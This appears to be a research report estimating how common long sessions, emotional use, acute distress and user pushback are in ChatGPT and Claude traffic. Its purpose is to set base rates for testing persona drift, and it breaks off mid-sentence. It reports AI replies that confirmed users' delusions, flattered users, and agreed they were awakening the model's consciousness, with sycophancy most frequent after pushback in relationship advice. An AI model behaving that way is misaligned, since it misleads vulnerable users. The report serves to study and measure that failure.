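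The donors had an average of 461 conversations each. If only one conversation in 500 passed 100 turns, there would still be an average of nearly one such conversation per donor, though a few donors might account for most of them.

### Long sessions with software agents

Many of the longest sessions involve agents, models that carry out a task by reading files, running commands and reacting to the results. A February 2026 Anthropic study measured how long Claude Code works without human intervention. The median was about 45 seconds, as The Decoder reports in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, nearly doubled from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, so measurements of agent sessions go out of date quickly. The January figure is about 60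 times the median, which means this distribution also has a heavy tail.

These figures describe single turns. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reported that users averaged 20 hours of Claude Code per week. That average does not show how long a session lasts or how much of it the user spends typing.

Academic data give a better idea of how much of a session comes from people. In *TraceLab* (2026), a study of the computing load of coding agents, sessions averaged more than nine user requests, and the 99th percentile was 137. Each request led to about eight steps by the agent and 11 uses of outside tools. At that rate, a session with 137 requests would involve about 1,100 steps, and the agent would begin most of them in response to a tool's output. The logs of one software project, described in *Codified Context* (2026), contain 2,801 human prompts and 16,522 autonomous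 agent turns over 283 sessions, so about one interaction in seven came from a person.

Hours of tool use differ from a long conversation with a person. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, the model's character depended mostly on the latest user message. A 45-minute turn contains only one such message, followed by code, file listings and error reports. That text doesn't include a user disclosing a personal crisis or pleading with the model to change its mind. The model may process more tokens than in a long, intimate conversation but receive far fewer of the messages known to cause drift.

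Agent sessions may also cause drift, as Ding and colleagues' coding sessions suggest. But a laboratory needs a separate base rate for them, because combining agent and chat hours would make long human conversations look far more common than they are.

Some agent sessions are also long conversations. About one in a hundred *TraceLab* sessions has roughly 137 requests or more. A programmer whose agent keeps failing may well become angry or start to pressure it. The public *TraceLab* data cannot show how often this happens, because the researchers removed the message text to protect privacy. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of coding sessions from hundreds of users, is more promising because it classifies users' prompts and sorts sessions by the user's manner, with categories such as "expert nitpicker" and "mind changer".

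Elapsed time is a poor measure for ordinary chats too. The donated ChatGPT conversations had only six turns but lasted 16.6 hours on average, because people left them open and came back later. In ShareChat, ChatGPT users took an average of 26 minutes to answer a reply, even after Yan and colleagues removed the most extreme delays. The number of user turns is the most useful single measure of conversation length, and token count is a separate measure of how much text the model has to handle.

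### The missing percentiles

No provider of a general-purpose chatbot has published the 95th, 99th or 99.9th percentile of conversation length, in turns or tokens, or the share of conversations that pass 100 turns. Microsoft's 2023 figure of roughly 1% is the only share of very long chats that a provider has released. Anthropic has released a 99.9th percentile for Claude Code, but it measures minutes of autonomous work.

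The public collections do not show how common very long conversations are. Zhao and colleagues give no share for any length above ten turns. Yan and colleagues mention outliers with hundreds of turns but not how often they occur, and Biswas and Lin state that their summary data contain no percentiles for individual services. Some people who were harmed had very long chats that fall in this unmeasured range.

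A mean and a standard deviation can at least set a ceiling. By a standard result in probability, Cantelli's inequality, the share of the donated conversations with 100 or more turns cannot exceed

17.8² / (17.8² + (100 − 6.0)²) ≈ 3.5%

The true share could be a small fraction of that. A laboratory that drew 2,000 conversations at random from these histories could expect anywhere from almost none to 70 with at least 100 turns.

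## Emotional use and acute distress in ChatGPT

About 2% of ChatGPT messages concern relationships or personal reflection, according to OpenAI's usage research. Signs of acute distress, such as psychosis or suicidal intent, are much rarer, with OpenAI's estimates ranging from 0.01% of messages to 0.15% of weekly users. Both emotional use and acute distress matter for drift, because the models in Lu and colleagues' experiment drifted when users disclosed emotional vulnerability, whether or not the users were in crisis.

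### What the messages are about

The topic shares come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study that OpenAI wrote with economists from Harvard and Duke. They used a language model to classify a representative sample of messages from personal accounts, so that nobody had to read them. The sample contained about 1.5 million messages from 130,000 users between May 2024 and July 2025, as Entrepreneur reported in *Here’s How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI*. OpenAI's own summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gives the figure as 1.5 million conversations, which would be much more text, but messages are the unit that fits the study's method.

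Chatterji and colleagues classified messages individually because some people use a single ongoing conversation for many subjects. A message alone can be hard to interpret, so they also gave the classifier up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation. They compared its labels with human judgements on messages from WildChat.

Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of ChatGPT messages, and games and role-play for 0.4%, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At 2.5 billion messages a day, those shares are about 48 million and 10 million messages. An earlier Harvard Business Review article ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI, but it relied on posts in online forums such as Reddit, where people probably write about getting comfort from a chatbot more often than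 about getting help with a spreadsheet.

The 1.9% is a poor measure of emotional intensity because each message gets only one topic label. A request for help with a letter to an estranged parent could count as personal writing, and a frightened question about a lump could count as health advice. A calm question about dating etiquette might fall under relationships. Fiction also has its own label under writing, so the 0.4% for role-play may miss intimate role-play presented as a story.

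OpenAI's summary also sorts messages by intent and puts 11% of usage under "expressing", which it associates with personal reflection, exploration and play. OpenAI (2026) defines an expressing message as one that requests neither information nor a task. This definition seems to include "Thanks, that worked" but exclude "how do I stop feeling like this?", which is a request for advice. The share of emotional messages could therefore be above or below 11%.

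### What the 2026 data add

In February 2026, OpenAI turned the study into a regular data series called Signals. The latest release, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), classifies a million messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026, using the original study's instructions. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, Rijo (2026) went through all 24 of the release's spreadsheets and found that people now use ChatGPT less for work and coding and more for chatting, making pictures and looking things up.

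Messages unrelated to work rose from 48.4% of the total in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026 (Rijo, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, 2026). The larger share could include more emotional conversation, although most personal use is still practical. These figures are not comparable with those in the 2025 study, because OpenAI recalculated the earlier months from a larger sample. The 2025 study had already put non-work messages above 70% by June 2025, so combining the two series would show a fall even though each shows a rise.

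Signals could not track acute distress even if its classifier had a label for it, because OpenAI protects privacy by adding random noise to every figure and withholding any count of 100 or fewer. A condition present in 0.01% of messages would appear about 100 times in a monthly sample of a million, which is at the cut-off.

The series also excludes business accounts, deleted accounts, users who say they are under 18, and users who opted out of having their data used for training. People who confide in a chatbot have an obvious reason to opt out, so the sample may underrepresent emotional conversations.

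OpenAI has published separate figures on teenagers. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that average and says fewer than 2% of teenagers use the chatbot for more than three hours at a stretch. That share depends on the period measured, because if 2% of teenagers had such a session on a given day, the share who had one in a month could be far higher.

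Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* uses data that do not depend on OpenAI's sampling. For the report, 65,689 adults in the United States shared 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. Health and medicine was the largest of the 28 subjects, at one conversation in ten, rising to about one in eight around five and six in the morning. Some of the people asking about their health at those hours are presumably anxious or in pain, but the subject labels do not show how they feel.

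### Emotional cues and heavy users

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, looked directly for emotion in people's use of ChatGPT. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab jointly ran an automated analysis of over 3 million conversations, a user survey, and a trial that randomly assigned participants to different ways of using ChatGPT.

The automated analysis used 25 classifiers. Five broad ones tested each conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and possible dependence on the model. If any of these tests was positive, the software applied the relevant narrower classifiers, which tested, for example, whether the user was seeking support or whether the assistant had called the user by a pet name. Phang and colleagues checked each classifier on only a small set of examples, and say the results show general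 patterns rather than describe individual conversations precisely.

In a preliminary run on 398,707 conversations from late 2024, most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text conversations. The main analysis covered only Advanced Voice Mode, in which people speak with ChatGPT in real time. It compared a random group of voice users with "power users", who had ranked among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Its rates therefore cannot serve as base rates for ChatGPT as a whole, and they would probably be several times too high for text.

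The study is more useful for showing how unevenly emotional use is spread. Phang and colleagues calculated the share of each person's conversations that triggered each classifier, for about 6,000 mostly English-speaking power users. The typical user triggered most classifiers rarely or never, often in less than 1% of conversations. Only the top tenth of users triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

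If one person in ten has the emotional pattern, a test with 20 randomly drawn simulated users has a 12% chance (0.9^20) of including nobody who does.

Phang and colleagues also followed the power users over time, fitting a trend line to each person's daily rate of emotional cues. Most trends were flat or falling, but a small group's rates rose. A gradual change in how the model treated those users might explain the rise, but so might a bereavement or a divorce. The researchers could not distinguish between these explanations because they kept only the classifiers' labels, not the conversation text.

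The survey drew 4,076 replies. Only a minority in either group regarded ChatGPT as a friend, though power users were slightly more likely to. Among the roughly 400 English-speaking respondents whose conversations the researchers could classify, those who called it a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the classifiers detect something real. But the respondents were volunteers who answered a pop-up on the website, and Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so the survey may have missed some voice users.

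Emotional cues seem to be more common in ordinary voice conversations than in text ones because people who want emotional conversation choose voice. When Phang and colleagues randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, voice users did not clearly show more emotional cues than text users. The trial also assigned each participant to personal topics, practical topics or a free choice. It recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed 28 days of using ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day.

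Participants who spent the most time using ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent on it and socialised less at the end of the trial. This is only a correlation, because the trial did not assign hours of use, and people who socialised less at the start tended to use ChatGPT more. On average, participants became less lonely but also socialised less over the trial. There was no comparison group that avoided chatbots, so neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT.

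The labeling of the trial data also complicates the link between heavy use and emotional cues, because one positive message was enough to mark a whole conversation. If a classifier wrongly flagged one message in 200, it would mark 5% of ten-message conversations and 39% of hundred-message conversations, even if none contained any emotion. Phang and colleagues acknowledge this bias and ran an adjusted analysis. For the live traffic, they had the model judge each conversation as a whole.

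### Rates of acute distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious mental health problems. It covers psychosis (losing touch with reality), mania (an abnormally elevated and driven state), suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. These appear to be OpenAI's most recent figures of this kind.

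| Condition | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The 0.15% figure counts only users who show explicit signs of planning or intending suicide, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. A message such as "Everyone would be better off without me" could count towards the message figure without its sender counting towards the 0.15%. If the classifiers are accurate, the share of users who show any sign of suicidal thinking must be higher than 0.15%.

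Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that with 800 million weekly users, these percentages amount to about 560,000 people showing signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other groups. One person can belong to several groups, so the numbers should not be added together. The share of users in at least one group is between 0.15%, if the groups overlap completely, and 0.37%, if they don't overlap at all.

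A weekly rate also doesn't show how many people are affected over a longer period. The yearly share with signs of psychosis or mania could range from 0.07%, if the same people showed them every week, to about 3.6%, if different people did each week.

Acute distress is a small part of emotional use. The three message rates add up to at most 0.09%, while messages about relationships and personal reflection make up 1.9%, more than 20 times as much. A random sample of 2,000 messages would contain about 38 on relationships or personal reflection and about one with signs of suicidal thinking. About four in five such samples would contain no messages with signs of psychosis or mania.

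### A handful of messages per person

Comparing the rates for users and messages shows roughly how many flagged messages each flagged person sends:

flagged messages per flagged user = (share of messages flagged × average messages per user) / share of users flagged

In mid-2025, ChatGPT received 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users, according to Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*. That is about 26 messages per user. For psychosis or mania, the result is

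0.01% × 25.7 / 0.07% ≈ 3.7 messages a week

The same calculation gives about 5.1 messages for emotional attachment and 8.6 for suicide, though the suicide figure overstates the number per person because its message count uses the broader definition. All three results assume that people still sent about 26 messages a week in October and that OpenAI's distress rates cover only users' messages. If the rates also include the model's replies, the results roughly double.

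An average of 3.7 could mean that every flagged user sends three or four such messages, or that nine in ten send only one and the rest average about 28. The uneven pattern seems more likely, given how concentrated emotional use was in Phang and colleagues' data. Sustained conversations about delusions, the kind most likely to weaken a model's judgement, would then involve far fewer people than the 0.07% of users who were flagged.

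Even so, a conversation with one flagged message may expose the model to distress beyond that message. A user who describes being followed by aircraft and then asks twenty ordinary-sounding questions about flight paths may trigger the classifier only once, although the delusion shapes the whole conversation.

The user rates could also rise even if the message rates stayed the same. OpenAI reported in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) that people use ChatGPT more often, and for more kinds of tasks, the longer they have been using it. Someone who sends more messages in a week has more chances to send one that the classifier flags.

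### Correcting for classifier error

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change its estimates, because the conditions are so rare. In a footnote, it compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also says that catching a useful share of true cases means accepting some false alarms.

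If a classifier's error rates are known, one can work back from the share it flags to the true rate. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that it flags, which is another name for recall. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged group consists of the true cases it catches and the non-cases it flags by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

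Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

OpenAI has not published the sensitivity or specificity of its distress classifiers, so the following error rates are purely illustrative. Suppose a classifier flags 0.07% of users, with a specificity of 99.95% and a sensitivity of 80%. Then

true rate = (0.0007 + 0.9995 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.9995 − 1) = 0.0002 / 0.7995 ≈ 0.025%

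Among a million users, about 250 would be true cases. The classifier would catch 200 of them, miss 50, and wrongly flag about 500 other people. Only 29% of the 700 flagged users would be true cases, even though the classifier would be right about 99.95% of the users who weren't.

The result depends heavily on specificity, especially for the rarer condition. Keeping sensitivity at 80%:

| Illustrative specificity | True rate if 0.07% are flagged | True rate if 0.15% are flagged |
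|---|---|---|
| 99.93% | 0% | 0.100% |
| 99.95% | 0.025% | 0.125% |
| 99.99% | 0.075% | 0.175% |
| 100% | 0.088% | 0.188% |

With a flagged rate of 0.07%, a change in specificity of less than a tenth of a percentage point can move the estimated true rate from zero to slightly above 0.07%. The true rate exceeds the flagged rate when missed cases outnumber false alarms. Errors in sensitivity matter less: with specificity at 99.95%, lowering sensitivity from 80% to 60% would raise the estimate only from 0.025% to 0.033%.

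If the 0.07% of users that OpenAI reports is the uncorrected share its classifier flagged, the classifier's specificity must be at least about 99.93%. At 99.9%, it would wrongly flag about 0.1% of users, which is more than the reported total. OpenAI calls its figures estimates and does not say whether it has already corrected them for classifier error. If it has, correcting them again would make them too low.

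There is some reason to think that the flags for psychosis or mania are not mostly random mistakes. If they were scattered at random over ChatGPT's messages, few people would receive two, so about 0.26% of users would have at least one (0.01% of messages × 25.7 messages per user). OpenAI's figure is 0.07%, which means that the flags cluster in particular people, as real symptoms would. But false alarms can cluster too, since a novelist working on a delusional character could set off the classifier all week. The argument also assumes that OpenAI used the same criteria to count users and messages, which it did not do for suicide.

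### How well the model replied

OpenAI published its distress rates alongside an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. It estimated that the update had reduced unsatisfactory replies in real traffic by 65% for psychosis and mania, 65% for suicide and about 80% for emotional reliance. OpenAI counts a reply as unsatisfactory if it doesn't fully comply with the company's guidelines for such conversations. This category is broader than drift, because a model can miss a warning sign in its first reply without having moved away from its usual behaviour.

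Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 replies in difficult conversations, comparing the new model with the older GPT-4o. They judged that the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies, depending on the condition. Any two clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Two clinicians who each labeled half the replies undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time.

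Those agreement figures are for ratings of the quality of the model's replies, not for judgments of whether the user was psychotic or suicidal. They therefore can't be used as estimates of the sensitivity or specificity of the classifiers that produced the prevalence estimates. They do show that the rate of bad replies is uncertain even when experts judge each reply by hand.

In OpenAI's automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, the share of satisfactory replies rose from 27% for the previous version of GPT-5 to 92% for the updated version. Unsatisfactory replies fell by almost 90%, compared with an estimated 65% in real traffic. OpenAI picked these conversations because they were likely to make models fail, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. It built a set of long conversations about suicide and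 self-harm in the same way, and estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable on them.

OpenAI released only percentage reductions for real traffic, not the rates before or after. A 65% reduction could mean that unsatisfactory replies fell from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. With 18 billion messages a week, about 1.8 million would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If each received one reply, about 63,000 replies a week would be unsatisfactory in the first case and 6,300 in the second.

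## Vulnerable and dependent users in Claude conversations

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that about 2.9% of Claude.ai conversations are personal exchanges in which someone wants advice, support or company. It sorted emotional conversations by type but did not grade users' distress. A later study graded both the user's state and Claude's replies. It found that in roughly one conversation in 300, the user appeared severely vulnerable, for example because they were having suicidal thoughts.

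### Support, advice and companionship

For the 2025 study, Anthropic sampled 4,459,238 conversations from free and Pro accounts over 13 days in April. It called a conversation *affective* if an emotional or psychological need had led the user to talk with Claude in a direct, personal way. Qualifying types were counselling, coaching, interpersonal advice, companionship, and romantic or sexual role-play. Anthropic used a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to classify the conversations. It excluded role-play with fewer than four user messages and requests for content such as blog posts and stories.

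That left 131,484 affective conversations, most about interpersonal advice or coaching. Conversations counted as companionship if the user wanted friendship, social support, relief from loneliness or a mutual emotional connection. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1%. Anthropic attributes the scarcity of romantic and sexual role-play to Claude's training, which discourages it. An app designed for companionship could have a much higher rate.

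The 2.9% figure is a poor base rate for emotional intensity because it includes people calmly planning a career change and leaves out some frightened people. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) describes a separate check on 116,015 conversations. Of the conversations that Claude judged emotionally significant, 86% also belonged to an affective type. The rest often involved medical information, dreams or poetry. Someone who asks what a biopsy result means may be terrified, but the question would count as a search for information in the study.

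In a test on 100 conversations that users had chosen to share, human raters agreed with Claude about the type of conversation in 84.3% of cases. A test this small gives little information about precision when only 2.9% of conversations are affective. If Claude wrongly flagged 1% of the other conversations as affective, those mistakes would make up about a third of the affective total.

Anthropic also found that users averaged no more than 1.15 conversations in any affective category, and concluded that a few heavy users did not account for the results. But a random sample usually includes only a small share of any one person's conversations, so emotional use could still be concentrated in a few people.

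The study did not examine delusions or extreme patterns of use. It did look at very long conversations, with 50 or more user messages, but reports no figure for how common they were, only that they were not the norm. These conversations covered topics such as psychological trauma and AI consciousness, similar to those that made models drift in Lu and colleagues' experiment. In longer conversations, counselling or coaching occasionally turned into companionship.

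Users' language became slightly more positive from the first three messages of a conversation to the last three, which Anthropic considers reassuring. This is weak evidence that Claude stayed in character, because a user whose delusion Claude has just confirmed may also sound happier.

### A cheap screen and a stronger classifier

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined delusions as part of a study of *disempowerment*, in which talking to an AI leads someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely shows a person's true values, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the user.

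The researchers used Clio to analyse 1,499,397 randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. About 62% of conversations that week used Claude Sonnet 4.5. To save money, the researchers first had a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screen out plainly irrelevant conversations, such as debugging and factual questions, and told it to keep any doubtful ones. It kept 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%.

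The screen also removed jailbreak attempts and requests for harmful content, so the study gives no base rate for adversarial pressure. It may also have missed vulnerable users who were trying to get around Claude's rules.

A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three scales measure disempowerment potential, and the other four measure what Sharma and colleagues call amplifying factors, which may make disempowerment more likely. Only some of the rates are in the paper's text, but the others are in Anthropic's summary of the study.

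| Scale | What a severe rating means | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | The user is in acute crisis, extreme isolation or danger | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |
| Attachment | The user's identity or self-worth is bound up with Claude | about 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user cannot function without Claude | about 1 in 500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user treats Claude as a master, parent or deity | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |
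| Reality distortion potential | Claude confirms delusions or invents information | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion potential | The user hands moral judgement over to Claude | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Sharma and colleagues find severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 conversations and severe reality distortion potential in 0.076%. They calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean about 300,000 and 76,000 conversations respectively.

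All the rates are shares of conversations, not of users, because the researchers did not link conversations by the same person.

### Triggers and outcomes

Vulnerability, attachment, dependency and authority projection are features of the user, and each could trigger drift. Reality distortion potential depends mainly on what Claude says, so it is an outcome and partly the drift itself.

The 0.076% figure for severe reality distortion potential leaves out every delusional user to whom Claude responded well, and the study doesn't report how many there were. For example, if two people tell Claude that a neighbour is spying on them through the television, Claude might gently question one and tell the other that the signs are unmistakable. Only the second conversation would count as severe, even though both contain the same trigger.

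Using 0.076% as the base rate of delusional conversations would count Claude's failures twice, because that figure already depends on how often Claude validates delusional beliefs. For example, if delusional users appeared in 0.5% of conversations and Claude validated their beliefs in 15% of those, severe reality distortion would occur in about 0.075% of conversations. A lab that then put delusional users in only 0.076% of its test conversations would include them less than a sixth as often as they appeared in real ones.

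Reality distortion isn't always drift, because flattery may be part of a model's usual behaviour. The scale also covers invented facts and overconfident claims about what other people are thinking, such as telling a user that a colleague is definitely in love with them.

Some evidence suggests that reality distortion can escalate within a conversation. Sharma and colleagues grouped 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential into 132 clusters, and most of the cluster descriptions mention escalation. Users typically offered a suspicion, received confirmation and built on it. Problems with value judgements and actions usually stayed at the same level. But a model wrote the cluster descriptions and a model also interpreted them, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions did not always reflect the conversations accurately.

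The two scales for value judgements and actions mix the user's behaviour with Claude's response. Someone who keeps asking Claude which car to buy can receive a mild rating for value judgement distortion even if Claude responds appropriately every time. A high rating could therefore reflect a dependent user, a domineering model or both.

Even features of the user can partly result from the conversation. In one attachment cluster, users believed that they were awakening Claude's consciousness, and Claude often agreed that they had a special role, which may have deepened their attachment. Because Opus rated each conversation as a whole, the data do not show whether the attachment or the agreement came first. Vulnerability is the clearest trigger of the four, because a bereavement or an illness usually precedes the conversation.

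A user can be rated as vulnerable without expressing strong emotion. The classifier's instructions treat any suicidal thought, even a passive one, as severe, and generally raise the rating of users under 18 by one level. They also treat a relative's recent diagnosis with a serious illness as implying distress, even if the user doesn't mention any. A parent who calmly asks about chemotherapy could therefore receive a moderate rating, although a calm question may be less likely than an emotional disclosure to make a model drift.

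Many of the most troubled conversations were also long. Descriptions of severe vulnerability clusters mention about 8 to more than 300 exchanges, and a severe dependency cluster ranged from 40 to more than 300. Some of this association comes from the classifier's instructions, which use longer conversations as examples of the higher ratings. Three of the four examples of severe reality distortion have at least 40 messages. The instructions describe these counts as illustrative, but a classifier that follows the examples will tend to rate long conversations higher.

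Disempowerment potential was more common where the amplifying factors were stronger, as one would expect if those factors are triggers. However, the same model rated both from the same transcript. If it mistook fiction for a real crisis, for example, it could have overrated both the user's vulnerability and the harm in Claude's replies.

Severe vulnerability is about four times as common as severe reality distortion, occurring in 0.30% of conversations compared with 0.076%. Even if every case of severe reality distortion involved a severely vulnerable user, about three quarters of the conversations with such users would contain no severe distortion.

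Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had been harmed. In 0.048% of conversations, users indicated that they had adopted or acted on a false belief, about a tenth as many as had moderate or severe reality distortion potential. In 0.018%, users regretted something they had done on Claude's advice. Both figures are probably underestimates, since most people who regret sending a message have no reason to go back and tell Claude.

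### Sampling error and classification error

With 1.5 million conversations, chance has little effect on the rates. The usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* in a random sample of *n* conversations is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For severe reality distortion potential, this is

1.96 × √(0.00076 × 0.99924 / 1,499,397) ≈ 0.000044

which gives a range of about 0.072% to 0.080%. The corresponding range for severe vulnerability is 0.29% to 0.31%. These ranges assume that every label is correct.

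The evidence that the labels are correct comes from 50 conversations. One person rated each on all seven scales, producing 350 ratings. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Sharma and colleagues took the conversations from English-language user feedback and deliberately included extra severe cases, so the mix was unlike ordinary traffic.

Coming within one level is an easy standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for every conversation that was not truly severe. It is also the wrong standard for a rate of severe conversations, which depends on where the classifier draws the line between moderate and severe.

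Moderate cases of vulnerability greatly outnumber severe ones, so misrating a small share of them as severe can greatly inflate the severe rate. In a million conversations, Opus would rate about 18,000 as moderate and 3,000 as severe. Suppose the 18,000 moderate ratings are correct, but 1,800 of the conversations rated severe, a tenth as many, are also moderate. Only 1,200 severe ratings would then be correct, and the true rate would be about 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 330, assuming Opus missed no severe cases. Each of these mistakes would be off by only one level. If Opus instead rated severe cases as moderate, the true rate would be higher than the reported one.

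The screen probably introduces less error. Sharma and colleagues tested it by running both models on 5,000 conversations from user feedback. The screen removed 9% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe on any amplifying factor, and 12% of those with either an amplifying factor or disempowerment potential. If the screen also removed 9% of the severe vulnerability cases in ordinary traffic, correcting for this would raise the rate only from 0.30% to 0.33%. But the test treated Opus's ratings as correct, so it measured how often the cheaper screening model agreed with Opus, not how accurate either model was.

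The screen also makes false alarms less damaging. The 0.076% amounts to about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of the 110,233 that reached Opus. If Opus had rated all 1.5 million conversations, a false-alarm rate of 0.076% could have produced the entire result. With the screen, the rate would have to be about 1%. The validation is too small to rule that out, since a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would make no mistakes on a sample of 50 of them about 60% of the time.

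The authority projection results include clear false alarms. In the second most common pattern among the 539 conversations rated moderate or severe, users placed themselves above the AI, for instance by making it call them "Master". This is the reverse of what the scale measures, and under the classifier's instructions such conversations should have been rated "none". In one cluster, 15 to 20 cases involved phrases like "Problem solved, my master" in code or in the AI's replies. The rates for this scale are therefore less reliable than those for the other scales, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating any of the study's rates as precise.

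### Differences between subjects

Disempowerment potential was much more common in personal conversations than in technical ones. Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe rating on at least one of the three potential scales in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The figure was about 5% for healthcare and wellness, about the same for society and culture, and less than 1% for software development. Anthropic's description of the chart gives somewhat higher figures, including about 9.5% for relationships and lifestyle.

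These percentages include problems that sound mild, such as asking Claude to write several messages to a partner, and they describe outcomes more than triggers. They don't show how many users discussing each subject were vulnerable. Claude could give poor answers about relationships more often than about health even if the same share of users were in distress in both groups.

The overall rates also depend on what the conversations are about. About 40% of them involved software development. If almost none of those users were severely vulnerable, the rate among everyone else would be about 1 in 200, compared with 1 in 330 overall. A service with fewer programmers could therefore have a higher rate than Claude.ai even if its other users were no more vulnerable.

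### The rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues could not repeat the December analysis on older traffic. They instead looked for a trend in conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, which Anthropic keeps longer. They applied the same classifiers to 563,612 of these from October 2024 to November 2025, with nearly equal numbers in each full month.

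Moderate and severe levels of both disempowerment potential and the amplifying factors became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Vulnerability rose most, and by November about 4% of the rated conversations had a moderate level of it. That is more than twice the rate in the December sample, but Sharma and colleagues advise against comparing the two because people choose which conversations to rate.

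The rise came soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. The new models may have validated users more readily or attracted people who wanted emotional support. But the increase continued over several months instead of appearing all at once, which suggests that the releases were not the only cause. A shift towards personal subjects explains at most part of the increase, because the rates also rose within the subjects where problems were most common.

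Users may also have become more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles. Sharma and colleagues think it less likely that people's lives became so much harder within a year.

Vulnerable users' share of rated conversations could have risen because models improved, even if those users behaved exactly as before. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 rated conversations involve a vulnerable user, and many of the other 980 are complaints about broken code. If the code improves and the other 980 fall to 490, vulnerable users will account for 20 of 510 rated conversations, and their share will have risen from 2% to 3.9%.

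Some of the data fit this explanation. Software's share of the rated conversations fell over the period, while the share of ratings that were positive rose from 76% in October 2024 to 84% a year later. But conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential also received more positive ratings than average, so an increase in them could have helped raise the overall share. The ratings alone cannot separate these explanations.

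## Pushback, rule-breaking and abuse by users

Adversarial pressure ranges from mild doubt about a piece of advice to sustained attempts to obtain dangerous material. Mild pressure is common; people who ask Claude for relationship advice push back in about a fifth of conversations. Figures related to deliberate rule-breaking range from about 0.3% to 4% of Claude conversations, but they measure different things, and attackers have reasons to avoid being counted.

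### Pushback against personal advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) has the best figures on disagreement. It covered about 639,000 Claude.ai conversations, filtered for unique users. A classifier identified 37,657 (6%) in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. Health made up 27% of these conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

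Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the guidance conversations for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In some relationship conversations, Claude agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account. In others, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

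Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains. They might criticise Claude's first assessment, for example, or add a flood of one-sided detail. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. (In its 2025 study of emotional conversations, Anthropic used "pushback" for the reverse, Claude resisting the user, so the two studies' rates are not comparable.)

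Few studies measure both a trigger and the behaviour it may cause in the same traffic. Here one can estimate how much of the sycophancy occurs under pressure. Since relationships make up 12% of the guidance conversations,

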